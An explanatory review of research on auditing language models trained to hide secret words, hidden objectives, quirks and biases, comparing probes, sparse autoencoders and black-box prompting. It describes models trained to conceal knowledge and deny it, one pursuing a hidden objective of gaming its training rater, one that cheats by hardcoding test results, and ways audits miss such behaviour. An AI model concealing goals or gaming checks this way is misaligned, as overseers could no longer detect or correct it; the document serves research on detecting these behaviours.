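Ordinary language models don't come with right answers to check a method against, and artificial activations, which do, don't come from a real network. Researchers can get some of both advantages by training a network on something they can check. Board games were an early choice. A network trained on records of chess or Othello games receives only the moves, but researchers can use those moves to compute the true board position at any point. In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues scored sparse dictionaries on how well they recovered the board from such networks.

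A board position is very different from a belief or an aim, so researchers later built test beds by training an ordinary language model to hold a secret word or a hidden objective. They call these models "model organisms", after the mice and fruit flies used in biology. Because they know what they trained into the model, they can test whether a method finds it and whether simply talking to the model works just as well.

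### Correct for Alice, wrong for Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 sets of questions, producing 96 models. Each model answers correctly if the prompt contains the name Alice and makes a systematic mistake if it contains Bob. In the addition task, for example, the model calls a sum true for Bob only if the first digit is one too high, so 45 + 21 = 76 is true and 45 + 21 = 66 is false.

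The aim was to read the correct answer from the activations while the model was giving Bob's answer. The researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. They measured the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A probe trained to reproduce Bob's answers scored 0.53, and one trained and tested on Alice's questions scored 0.87. A probe that scores 0.70 therefore recovers (0.70 − 0.53)/(0.87 − 0.53), or 50 per cent, of the gap. The average results were:

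| Method | Trained on Alice's easy questions | Trained on all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Best supervised probe | 75% | not tested |
| Contrast-consistent search (CCS) | 54% | 15% |
| PCA on contrast pairs | 54% | 36% |

Label-free methods are attractive mainly because they can learn from questions nobody can label, but here learning from such questions made both methods worse. One likely reason is that the correct answer and the model's output agree on Alice's questions but differ on Bob's, and neither method has a rule that favours the correct answer.

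The label-free methods were also sensitive to wording. When Mallen and colleagues phrased the questions in at least ten ways for Mistral 7B, the recovered gap fell from 67 per cent to about zero for CCS and from 59 to 6 per cent for PCA. The gap recovered by a supervised probe on the same contrast pairs fell only from 87 to 83 per cent.

The one advantage of the label-free probes was that if they worked well on Alice's questions, they usually worked on Bob's too, whereas supervised probes on later layers sometimes switched to predicting Bob's answers. The researchers also built an anomaly detector that learned what probe outputs normally look like on Alice's easy questions. With CCS probes, it had a 90 per cent chance of ranking one of Bob's hard questions as more unusual than one of Alice's. Such a detector can indicate that the model is behaving differently, but it doesn't reveal the right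 answer.

An auditor who noticed that the model answers incorrectly when the prompt contains "Bob" could get the correct answer without a probe by changing "Bob" to "Alice". Later test beds include models trained to conceal what they know.

### Comparing internal readouts with asking

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained three kinds of model to use a secret but deny having it. The first gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold". The second follows an instruction that appears in the prompt only in encoded form. The third gives advice suited to a user of one gender but claims not to know the user's gender.

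A smaller language model then acted as the auditor and tried to guess the secret. The researchers told it what kind of secret to look for, which made its task much easier than open-ended discovery. They gave it information from SAEs or from the logit lens, which applies the model's final prediction step to an earlier layer to see which words it favours there. To find informative SAE latents, they used the score

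(average activation in the prompt) × log(1 / how often the latent fires in general).

A latent with an average activation of 2 that fires on 1 per cent of tokens scores 2 × ln 100, or 9.2. One with an average activation of 4 that fires on half of tokens scores 4 × ln 2, or 2.8.

On ordinary questions, both kinds of readout helped the auditor in most settings. As a control, the researchers took the same readouts from the original models, which lacked the secrets. These helped only with the encoded instructions, which the original model could already partly decode. The useful information therefore came mainly from the planted secrets.

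Black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, did better when the researchers asked for the secret directly. The simplest method began the model's reply with "My secret is:" and let the model continue. Methods of this type succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time for the encoded instruction and the user's gender. SAEs and the logit lens helped less, partly because a model can refuse to answer without using its secret, and its activations may then not contain the secret. Hardly any method worked for the secret word.

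Marks and colleagues (2025) tested human auditors instead. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, getting high scores from the automated system that rates responses during training, and to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that did not know the objective found it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes SAEs as one of several techniques in this audit. This is evidence that people can find a hidden objective with such tools, but the overall success rate does not show how much SAEs contributed.

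People cannot repeat a blind audit once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the investigator. They trained each of 14 behaviours into Llama 3.3 70B in four ways, giving 56 models. The behaviours include flattery, inventing citations and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. The agent audited each model 16 times with each set of tools, making ten guesses per audit. An audit counted as successful if any guess was right.

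With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of audits. SAEs provided little benefit on any type of model. The best tool was black-box and had a 58.0 per cent success rate. It used another language model to write many text fragments, which the target model then continued without the usual chat format.

SAEs did help in individual cases. One group of models expressed scepticism about AI regulation when discussing specific laws. For one of these models, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 audits by chatting, 8 of 16 with SAEs, and 15 of 16 with each of two black-box tools.

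The agent also failed to use some good evidence. One model cheats on programming problems by hardcoding the expected test results. The SAE showed latents for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked generic coding questions instead of testing for the cheating. A low success rate with a tool can therefore reflect the investigator's limitations as well as the tool's.

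### When the model's explanation gives the secret away

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pando* that many tests do not distinguish reading a model's internals from getting the model to explain itself through prompting. If a model will explain its behaviour when prompted well, a tool may appear to reveal something internal when it has only helped the investigator ask a better question. They call this the elicitation confounder.

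To control for it, they trained 720 models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten details in the prompt. Each model follows a hidden rule that uses one to four of these details. The researchers trained some models to explain their rule correctly, some to give a false explanation, and some to give only the decision. An investigator received ten of the model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool, and had to predict its other decisions. The average accuracies include:

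| Information in addition to ten decisions | No explanation trained | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| SAE latents | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |

Asking the model for an explanation worked best when the explanation was true, but did slightly worse than having no extra information when the explanation was false. SAE latents did not help in any of the three cases. Relevance patching helped by estimating how much each detail in the prompt affected the decision.

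Zhong and colleagues also checked whether each tool's scores could separate the details in the rule from the irrelevant ones. SAE scores did no better than chance. A latent for a car's colour can fire whenever the prompt mentions the colour, even if the model ignores colour in its decision. The investigator may therefore learn nothing about the rule from a latent that correctly describes the input.

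These three studies used publicly available SAEs that other researchers had trained before the secrets were planted, so the SAEs may have no latent for the new rule or behaviour. The poor results are therefore evidence about auditing a newly modified model with an existing SAE. An SAE trained on the modified model might do better.

### Whether planted variables are easier to find

One objection to all these test beds is that fine-tuning on a small, specialised dataset may leave unusually clear traces, whereas a behaviour that arose during ordinary training could be spread more widely through the model's activations. Cywiński and colleagues encountered this problem in an earlier draft. They had not mixed unrelated conversations into the training data for two of their three kinds of model, and the internal readouts were unrealistically effective at finding the secret word. They retrained the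 models with ten times as many unrelated examples as examples that taught the secret.

Zhong and colleagues reply that failures on planted models are still informative, because a method that cannot find a simple rule under favourable conditions is unlikely to succeed in a real audit. Researchers make the same argument for testing SAEs on simulated activations. The argument depends on planted models being easier to audit than real ones.

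Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the method of planting a quirk matters. They trained three harmless quirks into small models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. For each quirk, they used seven training methods, adjusted so that the resulting models showed the quirk about equally often. They then tried to identify the quirks with several tools, including activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations.

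Success varied greatly between training methods, and their ranking changed from quirk to quirk. The most realistic method built the quirk into the model's original preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse responses. Activation oracles identified the quirk only 10.8 per cent of the time in these models, compared with an average of 41.1 per cent across all seven methods. The researchers also trained 96 "student" models to imitate the responses of models that had a quirk. The average was 16.3 per cent for students of the trained models. SAEs gave so little valid signal that the researchers left them out of the main comparison.

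These results support the objection, since the usual ways of planting a quirk often made it easier to find. They also cast doubt on the simplest remedy, which is to mix in unrelated data. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, mixing in an equal amount made the quirk harder to find in two, made it easier to find in two, and made little difference in four.

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, show that unrealistic planting can also make a model harder to read, because narrow training can damage its general abilities. They re-examined 19 of the models with harmless quirks and found that the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. They also retrained 80 of the models with hidden decision rules, and the logit lens tended to improve most on those whose general abilities improved most.

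These are correlations, so some other effect of the training method may explain them. But they weaken the argument that a method which fails on planted models would also fail on real ones, because the planted models may be harder to read than undamaged ones.

Wang and colleagues therefore recommend checking that a planted model still resembles the original in its knowledge, conversation, reasoning and activations. One way to keep it similar is to average the two models' weights:

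W = (1 − q)W_original + qW_trained.

With q = 1, the model keeps the full effect of the training, and with q = 0 it is the original model. Values in between weaken the planted behaviour somewhat but make the model behave more normally elsewhere.

They apply these checks to a new set of models with planted medical biases. One favours a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, another favours aggressive treatment for young patients, and the third favours low doses for Asian patients. Each test question has a counterpart without the relevant detail, to distinguish a model that diagnoses rheumatoid arthritis more often in women from one that diagnoses it in everyone. Again, an investigator agent was more successful at finding the biases when training had better preserved the original model. These biases are a more realistic concern than a fixation on submarines, because a medical model could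 plausibly learn them from ordinary training data.

### What ten successes out of ten establish

Suppose a method finds the planted variable in all ten models in a test. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of ten successes is (1 − p)¹⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26.

A method that fails 26 per cent of the time would still get a perfect score in about one test out of 20, so at 95 per cent confidence the result rules out only higher failure rates. Lowering the 26 per cent limit to below 5 per cent would take 59 successes in a row, and lowering it to below 1 per cent would take 299.

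The calculation also assumes that the ten models are independent, random draws from the population the researcher wants to know about. Ten copies of one base model, trained by the same recipe to hide different words, may share whatever makes their words easy to find. They would then provide less evidence than ten unrelated models.

*AuditBench* shows how misleading it can be to test tools on only one kind of model. The best black-box tool succeeded 86.6 per cent of the time on models trained with documents describing the planted behaviour and with the weaker of two forms of training against confessing. At that rate, a researcher who ran ten tests would get a perfect score about 24 per cent of the time. But on models trained with example conversations and with the stronger training against confessing, no tool improved the agent's success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points over ordinary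 chat.

Ten successes on models with secrets also do not show how often a method raises false alarms. One tool in *AuditBench* changed the target model's activations in a direction meant to make it more honest. The altered models often reported faults they did not have, and the agent's success rate fell from 35.5 to 22.3 per cent. To measure false alarms, researchers would have to include models without a planted behaviour and count how often the investigator reports one.

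### Deception is harder to plant than a secret word

Researchers can plant a secret word and confirm that the model uses it. Planting strategic deception is harder because they must also establish what the model believes and what it is trying to achieve. Smith and colleagues compare reflexive lying to an opossum playing dead, and strategic deception to a poker player who bluffs because of what an opponent will think. A detector that works on reflexive lies may miss strategic ones.

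One proposed solution is to plant a belief by training a model on many documents that present a false claim as true, then train it to deny the claim. Smith and colleagues point out that researchers would still have to check whether the model had acquired the belief, using the same imperfect methods they would use on any other model. Training the model to deny the claim makes this check harder, because the model no longer states what it is supposed to believe.

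A partial answer is to train models to hold beliefs that affect more than what they say about those beliefs. Cywiński and colleagues did this with the user's gender. On questions whose best answer depends on gender, their model scored similarly to the original model when the original was told the gender in the prompt. This is good evidence that the trained model used the secret. Its denials may simply be a reply it learned to give, so the scores are not evidence that it was trying to mislead anyone.

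Instead of planting a secret, researchers could label a response as deceptive when the model writes out a plan to deceive. Smith and colleagues consider such labels sound for current models, but a detector tested only on these cases may just be recognising written plans, and could miss deception by a model that doesn't write its plan down. Researchers could also study agents, whose actions can contradict their statements. Actions provide better evidence of belief than conversation alone, but a realistic task also increases the number of innocent explanations for what an agent does.

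Deception detectors may still generalise from simple lies to strategic ones, as many machine-learning methods have generalised in the past. But Smith and colleagues argue that developers need evidence of this before they respond to a detector's alarm with a costly step, such as delaying a model's release.

### Label-free features in a system card

Developers already use features found without supervision to assess models in which nobody planted a known variable. Anthropic used SAE latents, activation oracles and other interpretability methods in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. The 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a similar assessment, which used an SAE trained on activations from about two thirds of the way through the model's layers. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the card's methods, the latents had labels such as "strategic manipulation",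 "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

The assessment included two causal checks. The first used gradients to identify the latents that mattered for a response, by estimating how much the output would change if a latent fired slightly more or less. The second examined the model's internal representations of being tested, which may be present even when the model does not mention that it is being tested. According to Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, Anthropic suppressed these representations and studied whether the model's behaviour changed.

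Both checks go further than reading a latent's label, but neither establishes that the label is right. A latent labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" might respond to any text about wrongdoing, including a neutral news report. Testing the label would require new examples in which guilt and mentions of wrongdoing occur separately. Like other steering experiments, the suppression test also needs a control that suppresses unrelated directions of similar strength.

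*Pando* gives a reason for caution about the gradient check. Its SAE tool also used gradients to choose the most relevant latents, and the results did not help the investigator predict the model's decisions. The same failure may not occur with Anthropic's SAE, which was trained on a snapshot of the model from late in its development. *Pando* tested a model with only 2 billion parameters and used an SAE trained before the rules were planted.
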